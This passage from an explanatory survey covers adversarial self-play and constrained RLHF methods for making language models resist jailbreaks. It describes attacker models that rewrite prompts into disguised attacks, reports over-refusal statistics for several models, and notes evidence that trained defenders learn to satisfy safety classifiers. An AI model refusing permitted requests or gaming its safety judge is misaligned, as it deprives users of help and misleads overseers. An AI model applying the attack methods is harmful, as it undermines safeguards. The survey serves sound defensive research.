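$$\hat A_P=\frac{A_P-\operatorname{mean}(A_P)}{\operatorname{std}(A_P)},\qquad P\in\{\text{attacker},\text{defender}\}$$

Suppose that late in training the attacker usually scores −2 and occasionally 0, while the defender usually scores +2. The average over both roles is close to 0, so if training compared every score with this average, the attacker's best prompts would count as average and almost anything the defender wrote would count as good. Comparing each role's scores with that role's own average makes the attacker's 0 count as a success. Liu and colleagues found this step critical.

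Training on the game rewards alone can make a model safe but poor at conversation, because any harmless answer to a harmless question earns the full reward, even a useless one. Liu and colleagues therefore ran supervised fine-tuning on 30,000 harmless examples at the same time as the reinforcement learning. The original model wrote the answers in these examples, then wrote reasoning that could have led to them.

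### A proof that the ideal defender is safe

Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about an idealised version of this game. The attacker picks a prompt $x$, the defender gives a reply $y$, and a judge gives a score $r(x,y)$ of −1 if the reply is unsafe and between 0 and 1 if it is safe. The defender tries to maximise the average score $V$ and the attacker tries to minimise it, so the game is zero-sum.

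A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies, here $\pi_A^*$ for the attacker and $\pi_D^*$ for the defender, such that neither side can do better by changing only its own policy. The average score at equilibrium is the value of the game. The proof assumes that a refusal scores exactly 0, because it is safe but unhelpful. The defender could therefore switch to refusing everything and be sure of a 0. At equilibrium no switch would help it, so the value of the game must be at least 0. The attacker, for its part, could switch to sending one prompt over and over. At equilibrium that wouldn't help it either, so no prompt can have an average score below the value of the game:

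$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_D^*(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\;\ge\;V(\pi_A^*,\pi_D^*)\;\ge\;V(\pi_A^*,\pi_{\text{refuse}})\;=\;0\qquad\text{for every prompt }x$$

An unsafe reply would score −1, so the theorem concludes that the equilibrium defender replies safely to every prompt.

To see what this does and doesn't rule out, suppose the attacker has only two prompts: a disguised request for weapon instructions and a question about which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. The table gives the average score for each of four possible defenders.

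| Defender's policy | Weapon request | Cleaner question | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answers everything | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Refuses the weapon request, gives safety advice about cleaners | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Refuses the weapon request; about cleaners, gives safety advice 60% of the time and harmful instructions 40% | 0 | +0.2 | 0 |

Suppose the attacker always sends the weapon request. The defender that answers everything can't be at equilibrium, because it would score higher by refusing. Each of the other three defenders can be at equilibrium, because none of them can score more than 0 against the weapon request, and the attacker can't push any of them below 0 by asking about cleaners instead.

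A model that refuses everything satisfies the theorem, which does not require the model to be helpful. A model that gives harmful instructions about cleaners 40% of the time also satisfies it, because its average score on that question is still positive and the attacker has no reason to ask it. The theorem's last step assumes that the defender gives one fixed reply to each prompt, but dialogue models normally sample their replies. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that Self-RedTeam's guarantee holds only in expectation.

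They replace the Nash equilibrium with a stricter one, the subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must reply as well as it can to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. In the example, the only defender that meets this condition refuses the weapon request and always gives safety advice about cleaners. If some refusal or other fallback scores at least 0, a best reply must also score at least 0, so every reply the defender might give is safe. The proof is correct, but it doesn't depend on the attacker. It assumes that the defender already answers every prompt as well as possible, whereas training has to find the prompts where the defender doesn't.

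### Where training departs from the proof

Liu and colleagues say that their theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that training will reach one. Their runs stopped after 200 steps. The trained models still gave harmful replies to between 21% and 54% of the attacks in WildJailbreak's test set, so they were far from that equilibrium.

The proof also assumes an attacker that can send any prompt. Self-RedTeam's attacker rewrites a given seed prompt in a single message and is rewarded for keeping the seed's meaning. As a result, the defender does not train against attacks that unfold over a long conversation, for example.

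"Safe" in the theorem means that the judge, a classifier, labels the reply safe. If the judge misses some kind of harm, a defender at equilibrium could do that harm without penalty. The rewards used in training also don't match the theorem's scores, even when every label is right. The training reward adds two terms of equal size, which cancel to 0 for a harmful answer to a harmless prompt, so a score of 0 or more no longer implies that the reply is safe.

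The format and faithfulness terms break the zero-sum form, since the defender loses nothing when the attacker earns a point for keeping the seed's meaning. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues treat these terms as rules about which policies the players may use. The attacker must follow the format and remain able to write harmless prompts. The defender must follow the format and must not refuse harmless requests. Among the policies that obey the rules, the game is zero-sum again. Training can't enforce such rules exactly, so it penalises violations instead:

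$$\min_{\pi_A}\;\mathbb{E}[r]+\lambda\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi_A),\qquad \max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}[r]-\lambda\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi_D)$$

Here $\mathrm{Reg}$ measures how far a policy breaks the rules, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the penalised game becomes the game with strict rules. For a large but finite $\lambda$, the error is bounded.

This repair narrows the guarantee to attackers that follow the rules. It also leaves a gap in the proof, which relies on the defender being free to refuse everything. The new rules forbid that. The proof could instead use a policy that refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones safely, but this assumes that the defender can tell the two apart, and a good attack works by making that difficult.

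Sharing weights between the attacker and defender also departs from the theorem's setting. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its policy alone, but every update to a shared model can change both policies. The theorem gives a reasonable motive for training the two sides together but little evidence that any particular trained model is safe.

### How much safer the models became

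Liu and colleagues report that Self-RedTeam lowered attack success by up to 95%. The largest reduction was for Llama 3.1 8B on plainly worded harmful requests from the WildGuardTest test set, where harmful replies fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. Averaged over nine measures of how well a model refuses harmful requests, the relative improvement was 33% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 40% for the 7-billion version, and 45% for both the 14-billion version and Llama.

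The table shows attack success rates in per cent on two sets of disguised attacks. "Fixed" means the defender trained by reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts, and "self-play" means Self-RedTeam. Both include the supervised loss. The last row is for a version of Llama whose tendency to refuse had been removed (abliteration).

| Model | WildJailbreak: untrained | Fixed | Self-play | HarmBench: untrained | Fixed | Self-play |
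|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6 | 65.5 | 53.9 | 26.5 | 19.3 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4 | 56.6 | 48.9 | 27.8 | 15.9 | 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 | 13.1 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 25.9 | 21.4 | 25.9 | 13.7 | 14.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, abliterated | 99.1 | 43.2 | 24.0 | 65.4 | 26.0 | 22.1 |

Most of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning on fixed prompts. Adding the attacker produces a clear gain on WildJailbreak, the dataset that also supplied the seeds. On HarmBench it adds little, and two of the five models did slightly worse with it. The fixed prompts appear to have been the plain seeds, with no disguised versions. If so, some of the gain on WildJailbreak may come from training on disguised requests at all, rather than from changing them during training.

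The self-play attacker's attacks were 17.8% more diverse in meaning than those of an attacker trained alone against a fixed defender. The attacker trained alone was an easy baseline to beat, because it had come to rely mostly on one tactic. Compared with the untrained model's attacks, diversity rose by only about 4%. Counting tactics is more informative. GPT-4o sorted about 250 attacks from each attacker into 35 known tactics. The most common tactic made up 29.8% of the self-play attacker's attacks, compared with 86.3% for the attacker trained alone. A mix of tactics with an entropy of $H$ bits is as varied as $2^H$ equally common tactics. This number was 4.6 for the self-play attacker and 1.9 for the attacker trained alone.

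After training, most of the models refused slightly more of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts that look like attacks. The share that the Qwen models answered fell from 99.2% to between 96.6% and 97.9%, and Llama's share fell from 98.4% to 93.6%. The abliterated Llama, which had to learn refusal from scratch, dropped from 99.2% to 80.6%. On the harmless questions in XSTest, another over-refusal test, the four ordinary models all answered slightly more than before. Hidden reasoning made a large difference for Llama. Without it and the supervised loss, WildJailbreak attacks on Llama succeeded only 2.4% of the time, but Llama answered just 52.8% of the harmless prompts.

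Liu and colleagues also applied Sheshadri and colleagues' latent adversarial training to the same Llama model. The attack success rate on HarmBench fell to 2.3%, versus 13.8% for Self-RedTeam in the same comparison, but the model then answered only 0.4% of the harmless XSTest questions.

Factual knowledge hardly changed, with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, moving by less than half a point. Conversational quality fell sharply without the supervised loss. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's win rate against a reference model on AlpacaEval 2 dropped from 36.9% to 21.0%. With the loss it reached 38.1%, though Llama's win rate still fell from 24.7% to 21.4%. The loss only partly protected the ability to follow precise instructions, such as a word limit, and all four ordinary models lost between 6 and 9 points on IFEval, a test of that ability.

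Without the supervised loss, self-play took 44% to 48% longer than training on fixed prompts, about what one would expect from 50% more training examples. With the loss, self-play took 15% longer for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the same time for Llama. The full run took about three and a half hours on four H200 GPUs for Llama, and three hours for Qwen.

### Two models instead of one

Self-RedTeam uses a single model as both attacker and defender, which saves memory and makes the model search for its own weak points. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue that the two roles have different goals that should be kept separate. They say that training the model to refuse can carry over to its role as attacker, and that a model that can write harmful attacks when given the right instruction is necessarily unsafe as a defender.

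Liu and colleagues' data partly support this. In checks during training, the Llama attacker refused to write 25% of its attacks, while no Qwen attacker refused more than 0.1%. They reply that Llama's defence improved anyway. They also accept that a trained model can serve as an attacker, and recommend that developers add classifiers and a protective instruction before releasing one.

Paulus and colleagues' method, AdvGame, trains two separate models and changes the rewards. They argue that a zero-sum game lets the attacker win too easily, by confusing the defender into writing gibberish, which is neither a good answer nor a good way of declining. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker for getting the wrong kind of reply. On a harmful seed, the attacker's reward is higher the more fully the defender complies. On a harmless seed, it is higher the more the defender deflects, which means offering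 safe, related information in place of what the user asked for. The defender is rewarded for deflecting on harmful seeds and complying on harmless ones. Gibberish helps neither side, so the two rewards don't sum to zero.

The objection applies less to Self-RedTeam than it first appears. If WildGuard labels gibberish as harmless and as not a refusal, a defender that answers a harmless prompt with gibberish gets the highest possible score, and the attacker gets the lowest. In that case, Self-RedTeam's problem is that its judge doesn't distinguish useless answers from good ones, and the supervised loss has to compensate.

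AdvGame's judge is a general language model that compares replies in pairs, because language models choose between two replies more reliably than they score a single one. For each seed, the attacker writes two prompts and the defender gives two replies to each. The judge picks the better reply to each prompt, then the more successful of the two attacks. It can't pick a prompt that has lost the seed's meaning over one that has kept it.

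Both models learn from these choices by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It rearranges the exact solution of the RLHF objective to express the reward in terms of the policy, as $r(x,y)=\tau\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a constant that depends only on $x$. The constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which leaves a loss that depends only on the policy:

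$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Lowering this loss raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser. The attacker's loss has the same formula, with prompts in place of replies. To keep training steady, copies of the two models generate the prompts and replies, and each copy's weights are a moving average of its model's weights over recent steps.

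On Qwen2.5 7B, AdvGame cut attack success from 31.6% to 4.7% on HarmBench and from 69.6% to 8.5% on WildJailbreak. With Self-RedTeam, attack success was 16.8% and 41.1% in the same tests. On Llama, attack success with AdvGame was 7.4% on HarmBench and 6.4% on WildJailbreak, but the share of harmless WildJailbreak prompts that the model answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%. Paulus and colleagues call the loss of compliance slight, which is fair for Qwen (100% to 94.4%) but not for Llama.

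These results don't show that separate models caused the improvement. Paulus and colleagues used a judge with 32 billion parameters for Qwen and one with 70 billion for Llama, while Self-RedTeam's judge had 7 billion. They also allowed up to 768 GPU-hours of training (48 hours on 16 H200s), compared with about 12 for Self-RedTeam on a Qwen model of the same size. They trained one version of AdvGame with a judge that scores single replies, which they describe as the closest to Self-RedTeam. It got 14.9% on HarmBench and 22.3% on WildJailbreak. Separating the models and changing the rewards may therefore explain much of the gain on WildJailbreak but hardly any on HarmBench. This comparison still doesn't correct for the bigger judge and longer training.

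### Starting with a capable attacker

If both models start untrained, the defender can win too easily. MAGIC prepares the attacker first, as does AdvGRPO, the method in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Both then use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which draws several replies to the same prompt and measures each reply's score against the group's mean and standard deviation.

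In MAGIC, the attacker first learns to imitate examples of 20 rewriting strategies and the reasoning that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote to explain each rewrite. The two models then take turns training, starting with the defender, while the other stays fixed. Wen and colleagues object to Self-RedTeam's shared weights because the two roles' opposing goals pull the same weights in opposite directions. They also dropped hidden reasoning for the defender. In their tests on Qwen2.5 7B, requiring it cut the share of harmless XSTest questions that the model answered from 94.5% to 70.0%. Liu and colleagues found nearly the reverse with Llama, so whether hidden reasoning helps probably depends on the model and the training set-up.

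AdvGRPO first trains its attacker against GPT-4.1, a much stronger model than the defender used later. The attacker starts with single messages and can move on to conversations of up to five turns, in which it adapts to each reply. For joint training, Bullwinkel and colleagues start with the single-message attacker and switch between updating the attacker and the defender every ten steps.

GPT-4.1 also serves as the judge. It gives the attacker's prompt one score for how harmful a reply it obtained and another for how well it was written and kept to its aim. It scores the defender for safety on harmful requests and for helpfulness on harmless ones. AdvGRPO normalises each score within its group before adding them up. Otherwise, if one score ranged from 0 to 1 within a group and another only from 0.80 to 0.85, the second would hardly affect the differences between totals.

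Paulus and colleagues had found GRPO unstable for this kind of training, though they said better rewards and settings might help. Bullwinkel and colleagues found it stable in every version they ran, including three that each had one component removed. They also found that removing a model's refusals, known as abliteration, doesn't make it a good attacker. An abliterated Llama succeeded against GPT-4.1 on 14% of HarmBench requests with single messages, while a trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen attacker succeeded on 69.5%.

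### Comparing the four methods

All four papers trained a Qwen2.5 7B defender, so their results can be shown side by side. Each cell gives the rate before and after training, in per cent, and each paper measured its own method. DAN ("Do Anything Now") is a set of human-written jailbreak prompts meant to make a model drop its rules. AdvGRPO's figures are for a 7B attacker.

| Method | HarmBench attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN attacks | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered |
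|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 27.8 → 16.1 | 86.4 → 48.9 | 39.0 → 22.2 | 99.2 → 97.9 |
| AdvGame | 31.6 → 4.7 | 69.6 → 8.5 | 36.3 → 10.3 | 100 → 94.4 |
| MAGIC | 36.3 → 5.5 | 70.1 → 19.8 | 32.7 → 4.3 | 99.2 → 96.8 |
| AdvGRPO | 18.8 → 8.1 | 85.9 → 31.7 | 39.3 → 25.7 | 99.2 → 95.6 |

The untrained model is the same in every row, but its rate on HarmBench ranges from 18.8% to 36.3% because the papers used different judges and settings. Small differences between the methods are therefore not meaningful. Neither AdvGame nor Bullwinkel and colleagues' method changed compliance on XSTest by much. Bullwinkel and colleagues report 95.6% for their method, the same as the untrained model scored in their test. They claim a higher rate than AdvGame's 81.2%, but they copied that figure from Paulus and colleagues, whose untrained model scored only 82.4%.

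Self-RedTeam reported a fall in attack success on DAN from 39.0% to 22.2%, but two groups using different judges didn't reproduce it. Paulus et al. and Wen et al. both tested the released 7-billion-parameter model. One group found attack success unchanged at 36.3%, and the other found a drop from 32.7% to 32.3%. The released model may differ from those behind the published average, but a fall as large as the reported one should still have been visible.

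MAGIC's results also depend on the judge. Qwen3Guard, the classifier used as the judge in training, also scored most of MAGIC's tests. On undisguised HarmBench requests, the attack success rate against the MAGIC-trained model was 1.9% when scored by Qwen3Guard and 13.4% when scored by GPT-4o. For the untrained model, the two rates were nearly the same, at 25.0% and 25.6%. Self-RedTeam shows a similar gap (4.7% and 19.4%), even though it was trained on a different classifier's labels. The two tests also used different software, so this isn't conclusive. But the gap appears only after training, as one would expect if models partly learn to write replies that pass safety classifiers.

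### What a changing attacker adds

Each of the three later papers tested its method with parts removed, and none found that the changing attacker was the main source of safety.

When Paulus and colleagues stopped AdvGame's attacker from learning anything except the output format, attack success rose from 4.7% to 5.1% on HarmBench and from 8.5% to 16.6% on WildJailbreak. Other changes raised attack success on WildJailbreak more, to 30.8% with a judge that scored replies one at a time and to 49.5% without the moving average of the weights.

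Oddly, MAGIC's defender became more resistant when Wen and colleagues froze the attacker after its initial training. Attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded 12.7% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the full method. But the defender also became less useful. It answered 81.2% of the harmless XSTest questions instead of 94.5%, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 23.5% instead of 33.2%. Attacks also succeeded 12.7% of the time against a defender trained on plainly worded requests with no attacker, but it answered only 49.6% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts that look like attacks. In MAGIC, then, training against the attacker mostly taught the defender which suspicious-looking requests are harmless.

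For AdvGRPO, Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated each test with three random seeds. The other two papers don't report doing this for their tests of this kind. Starting with an unprepared attacker raised average attack success on WildJailbreak from 21.8% to 32.1%, but the standard deviation was 16.9 points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. A larger attacker seemed to produce a safer defender. When the attacker had 14 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, attack success fell from 8.1% to 4.7% on HarmBench and from 31.7% to 21.2% on WildJailbreak. However, the defender also refused more often, answering 88.8% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts instead of 95.6%.

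AdvGRPO's attacker also came to rely on a few ways of framing a request as it trained. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this may explain why their defender remained weak against DAN prompts, which look quite different. They tried two published methods for keeping GRPO's output varied. One stabilised the variety of words but left the main strategy unchanged, and the other increased diversity slightly but was hard to tune. Both methods act on individual tokens, but an attacker can change its wording while keeping the same strategy. The researchers suggest rewarding the attacker for strategies it hasn't used recently, or adding attacks from outside sources to the defender's training.

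## What safety training costs in helpfulness

Several defenders in these experiments became safer partly by refusing more requests. Llama trained with AdvGame, for example, refused about 30% of harmless prompts that look like attacks.

Much of models' refusal of harmless requests comes from the mix of training messages. If a model is trained only on attacks, its training includes no cases where refusing is a mistake. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) therefore train on harmful and harmless prompts together.

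A balanced mix of harmful and harmless training messages can still make a model refuse too many harmless requests. Suppose a certain phrasing is 20 times as common in harmful messages as in harmless ones. If half the training messages are harmful, about 95% of those with that phrasing are harmful, so refusing them all is nearly right. But if only 0.1% of real messages are harmful, only about 2% of those with that phrasing are, and refusing them all turns away 50 harmless requests for every harmful one. Including harmless training messages with the same phrasing, like those that Self-RedTeam's attacker writes, reduces this over-refusal.

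### How researchers measure over-refusal

A typical question in a test of over-refusal is "How can I steal someone's heart?" XSTest, from 2023, pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones of similar structure, so a tester can see whether a model reacts to the wording or to the meaning. OR-Bench, from 2024, is much larger, with a full set of about 80,000 prompts and a hard set of about 1,000.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, ran both tests on 21 models that anyone can download, most of them released before 2025. Two of these models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, also served as judges, labelling each reply a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. The judges gave similar over-refusal rates but quite different rates of unsafe answers. The table shows some of the OR-Bench results from one judge, in per cent.

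| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12 | 0.30 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 9.47 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.26 | 29.71 |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70 | 11.70 |

On XSTest, Llama 3 8B refused 4.22% of harmless requests and Qwen 2.5 7B refused 0.44%. Refusal rates can also be higher than average for harmless prompts that mention a particular group. On another test, Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Llama 3 8B refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

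*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) pooled 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets, 5,914 of them harmless, and gave them to six newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models refused very few prompts from the classic over-refusal sets, so these older tests are now close to saturated.

Models can still refuse harmless questions in specialist fields. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests models on biology research prompts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign prompts 91.7% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 41.7% of the time. Both refused every prompt outside the benign tier, whereas Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro refused almost nothing in any tier. The benign tier has only 12 prompts, with five replies to each, so a different set of prompts could give quite different percentages. Framing also affects refusal rates,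 and one alternative framing raised Nova Pro's overall rate from 0.6% to 86.7%.

### The exchange across a million messages

If a service receives 1,000,000 messages and 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful, safety training that cuts attack success from 20% to 2% reduces harmful replies from 200 to 20. If the same training raises over-refusal from 2% to 5%, wrong refusals of the 999,000 harmless messages rise from 19,980 to 49,950. The training prevents 180 harmful replies and adds 29,970 wrong refusals, or about 167 for each harmful reply prevented.

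More generally, let $q$ be the share of messages that are harmful, $\Delta_A$ the fall in attack success and $\Delta_R$ the rise in over-refusal. The exchange is worth making if

$$\frac{\text{cost of a harmful reply}}{\text{cost of a wrong refusal}}\;>\;\frac{(1-q)\,\Delta_R}{q\,\Delta_A}$$

Here the right-hand side is about 167. Working instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands of people easily exceed this threshold, but a crude joke almost certainly doesn't. Wrong refusals also differ in severity. Someone who can't get help with a poem loses a few minutes, while someone who can't find out which of their medicines are dangerous together may end up in hospital. It therefore makes sense for a model to refuse more readily on some subjects than on others. Refusing most biology questions could be defensible if a few of the answers might help someone start an epidemic, although it would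 make the model much less useful to biologists.

The example probably overstates the number of wrong refusals, because benchmarks measure over-refusal on requests chosen to look suspicious, and most real messages don't. If only 1% of the harmless messages look suspicious and the rise from 2% to 5% applies only to those, training adds about 300 wrong refusals, or fewer than two for each harmful reply prevented. But people whose attacks fail can try again, so preventing 180 harmful replies may lead far fewer than 180 people to give up.

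### Constraining harm while maximising helpfulness

Developers who train on one reward that mixes helpfulness with harmlessness never state how much of one they would give up for the other. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separates the two. Crowdworkers labelled a reply safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, then ranked the replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed with each other more often on these rankings (69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for harmlessness) than on a single overall preference (61.7%).

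The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model $R$. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels train a cost model $C$. If $y_w$ is the more harmful of two replies, and $s$ is $+1$ for a harmful reply and $-1$ for a safe one, the cost model's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_C=-\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_w)-C(x,y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(x,y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(x,y_l)\big)$$

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The other two push the cost of harmful replies above zero and the cost of safe replies below it, so zero marks the boundary between them. The policy then has to solve

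$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]+d\le 0$$

where $d$ sets a safety margin. Training handles the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$, a weight on cost that changes as training proceeds. The policy maximises $\mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda(\mathbb{E}[C]+d)$, while $\lambda$ rises whenever the average cost is over the limit and falls when it is under. Suppose one reply has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and another has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. At $\lambda=0.5$ they score 2 and 1.5 (leaving out the margin, which is the same for both), so training favours the riskier reply. At $\lambda=1$ they score 1 and 2, and training favours the safer one.

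Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of safety training on Alpaca-7B, a small 2023 model, and added red-team prompts from the second round on. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's replies harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's, and human evaluators also found the final model more helpful. The test prompts were largely about safety, though, and the main results don't include an over-refusal rate.

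Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. With GPT-4 as the judge, all of them gave a worse balance of helpfulness and harmlessness than the changing multiplier $\lambda$. This is a little surprising, because once $\lambda$ settles, the objective is the same as one with a fixed weight. The advantage probably comes from adjusting the weight during training, or from reaching a value between those tested.

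The constraint applies only to the average cost. Dai and colleagues first wrote it to cover every possible reply, then relaxed it because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that every reply will meet it. As a result, ninety-nine replies with a cost of −1 can offset one with a cost of 50.

Errors in the cost model also carry over to the policy, which would learn to avoid safe answers that the cost model marks as unsafe. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) found in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to keywords. It marked as unsafe a reply telling a novelist that a locked-in character should call a locksmith, and even a refusal to help someone obtain government data. They partly blame the rankings, because five replies produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so a safe reply can get a positive cost just for being slightly less safe than the others.

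Pandit and colleagues instead train their cost model on yes-or-no labels and replace the multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost is over the limit. They say this still controls only the average. They also label anything that could assist misuse as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose, which seems likely to increase refusals of legitimate questions.

### Testing the constraint on held-out prompts

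A model can seem to satisfy a constraint by luck, because developers estimate its average cost from a limited sample. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, set some prompts aside before training. On the remaining prompts, their method, HC-RLHF, enforces a pessimistic constraint:

$$\hat\mu_C+K(\delta)\,\hat\sigma_C\le\tau$$

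Here $\hat\mu_C$ and $\hat\sigma_C$ are the mean and standard deviation of the cost in the sample, $\tau$ is the limit, and $\delta$ is the acceptable probability of returning an unsafe model. The factor $K(\delta)$ is larger when $\delta$ is smaller or there is less data. The trained model then replies to the $m$ held-out prompts, and a test computes an upper bound on its true average cost,

$$U=\bar C+t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}$$

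where $\bar C$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the held-out costs, and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. If $U$ is over the limit, HC-RLHF returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. Suppose the limit is 0, $\delta$ is 0.1, the mean cost is −0.05 and the standard deviation is 2. With 4,000 held-out prompts, $U$ is about −0.01 and the model passes. With 1,000, $U$ is about 0.03 and the same model fails.

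Chittepu and colleagues prove that the probability of HC-RLHF returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit is at most $\delta$. This guarantee doesn't cover the share of replies that are safe. It also assumes that people will keep sending the same kinds of prompts after release. Attackers deliberately violate this assumption, and Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that it may not hold.

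The cost model weakens the guarantee further. Chittepu and colleagues train it only on comparisons, without Safe RLHF's terms for safe and harmful labels. A limit of zero then has no fixed meaning, because the cost model would fit those comparisons equally well with 5 added to every cost. That change could make a language model that passes the test fail it.

In 30 runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and $\delta=0.1$, HC-RLHF never returned a model over the limit. But every candidate passed the held-out test, so these runs don't show whether the test would reject a model that was over the limit. In a comparison on Llama 3.2 3B, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's reply more helpful than Safe RLHF's on 55 of 100 prompts and less helpful on 30. It judged the reply more harmless on 46 and less harmless on 29.

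Later methods apply the constraint differently. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a method that balances reward against cost as the model writes, without changing its weights. In *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Kline and Wei (2026) constrain the total cost over a continuing interaction instead of a single reply. Unlike Dai and colleagues, they also prove that training converges, but only for finite sets of states and actions.

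### A second model that suggests revisions

A penalty on harm lowers the score of a bad reply but gives the model no information about how to fix it. In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang and colleagues introduce WaltzRL, which trains a second model, the feedback model, to give that advice. The conversation model drafts a reply. The feedback model reasons about the draft privately, labels it unsafe, over-refusing or neither, and writes advice. If the feedback model has flagged a problem, the conversation model reads the advice and rewrites the reply. Both models start as copies of Llama 3.1 8B and stay in use after training, so an attack has to get past both.

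The conversation model's reward $R_c$ is 1 if a reply is both safe and not a needless refusal, and 0 otherwise. The feedback model's reward is

$$R_f=a\,L\,\big(R_c^{\text{revised}}-R_c^{\text{draft}}\big)+b\,L+c\,F$$

where $L$ is 1 if its labels match those of a judge model, $F$ is 1 if its output has the right format, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are weights. The difference in brackets is 1 if the advice repaired a bad draft and −1 if it spoiled a good one. Multiplying this difference by $L$ keeps the labels accurate. Without that, the feedback model learned to give useful advice but got worse at judging when a draft needed it.

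The feedback model trains first, while the conversation model is frozen. Both models then train together, with $b$ set to 0 because most drafts are fine by that stage, and a separate reward for correct labels would push the feedback model towards labelling every draft as fine.

The table shows average percentages over three sets of attacks and two sets of harmless prompts. The filter is Llama Guard 4, which replaces anything it classifies as unsafe with a refusal.

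| System | Attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 26.5 | 25.7 |
| Untrained, with filter | 9.0 | 29.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on the conversation model alone | 12.2 | 8.6 |
| Advice from an untrained feedback model | 13.4 | 12.7 |
| WaltzRL | 3.7 | 7.6 |

On WildJailbreak, unsafe replies fell from 39.0% to 4.6%. Over-refusal on OR-Bench fell to 9.9%. Training the conversation model alone with the same reward had already lowered over-refusal to 11.9%, so most of that fall comes from the reward, which gives nothing for a needless refusal. The feedback model mainly improved safety.

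WildJailbreak and OR-Bench also supplied the training prompts, so the gains measured on them may be inflated. On FORTRESS, a 2025 test that supplied no training prompts, attack success still fell from 40.4% to 6.2%. Over-refusal fell only from 6.0% to 5.4%, though it was much lower to begin with. Using two models adds some delay, but the feedback model triggered a rewrite on only 6.7% of ordinary requests.

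### Judging the reply instead of the request

WaltzRL gives a curt refusal of a harmful request the same reward as one that explains the danger and offers an alternative. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's safe-completion training, which gives the fuller reply a higher reward. Earlier OpenAI models learned to answer fully or refuse outright depending on what the user seemed to intend. A user who got a refusal could reword the question to sound innocent and get a complete answer.

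Safe-completion training first shows the model examples of full answers, general answers that leave out dangerous detail, and refusals that suggest something else. Reinforcement learning then scores each reply for helpfulness $h$ and safety $s$, both between 0 and 1, and multiplies them:

$$r=h\cdot s$$

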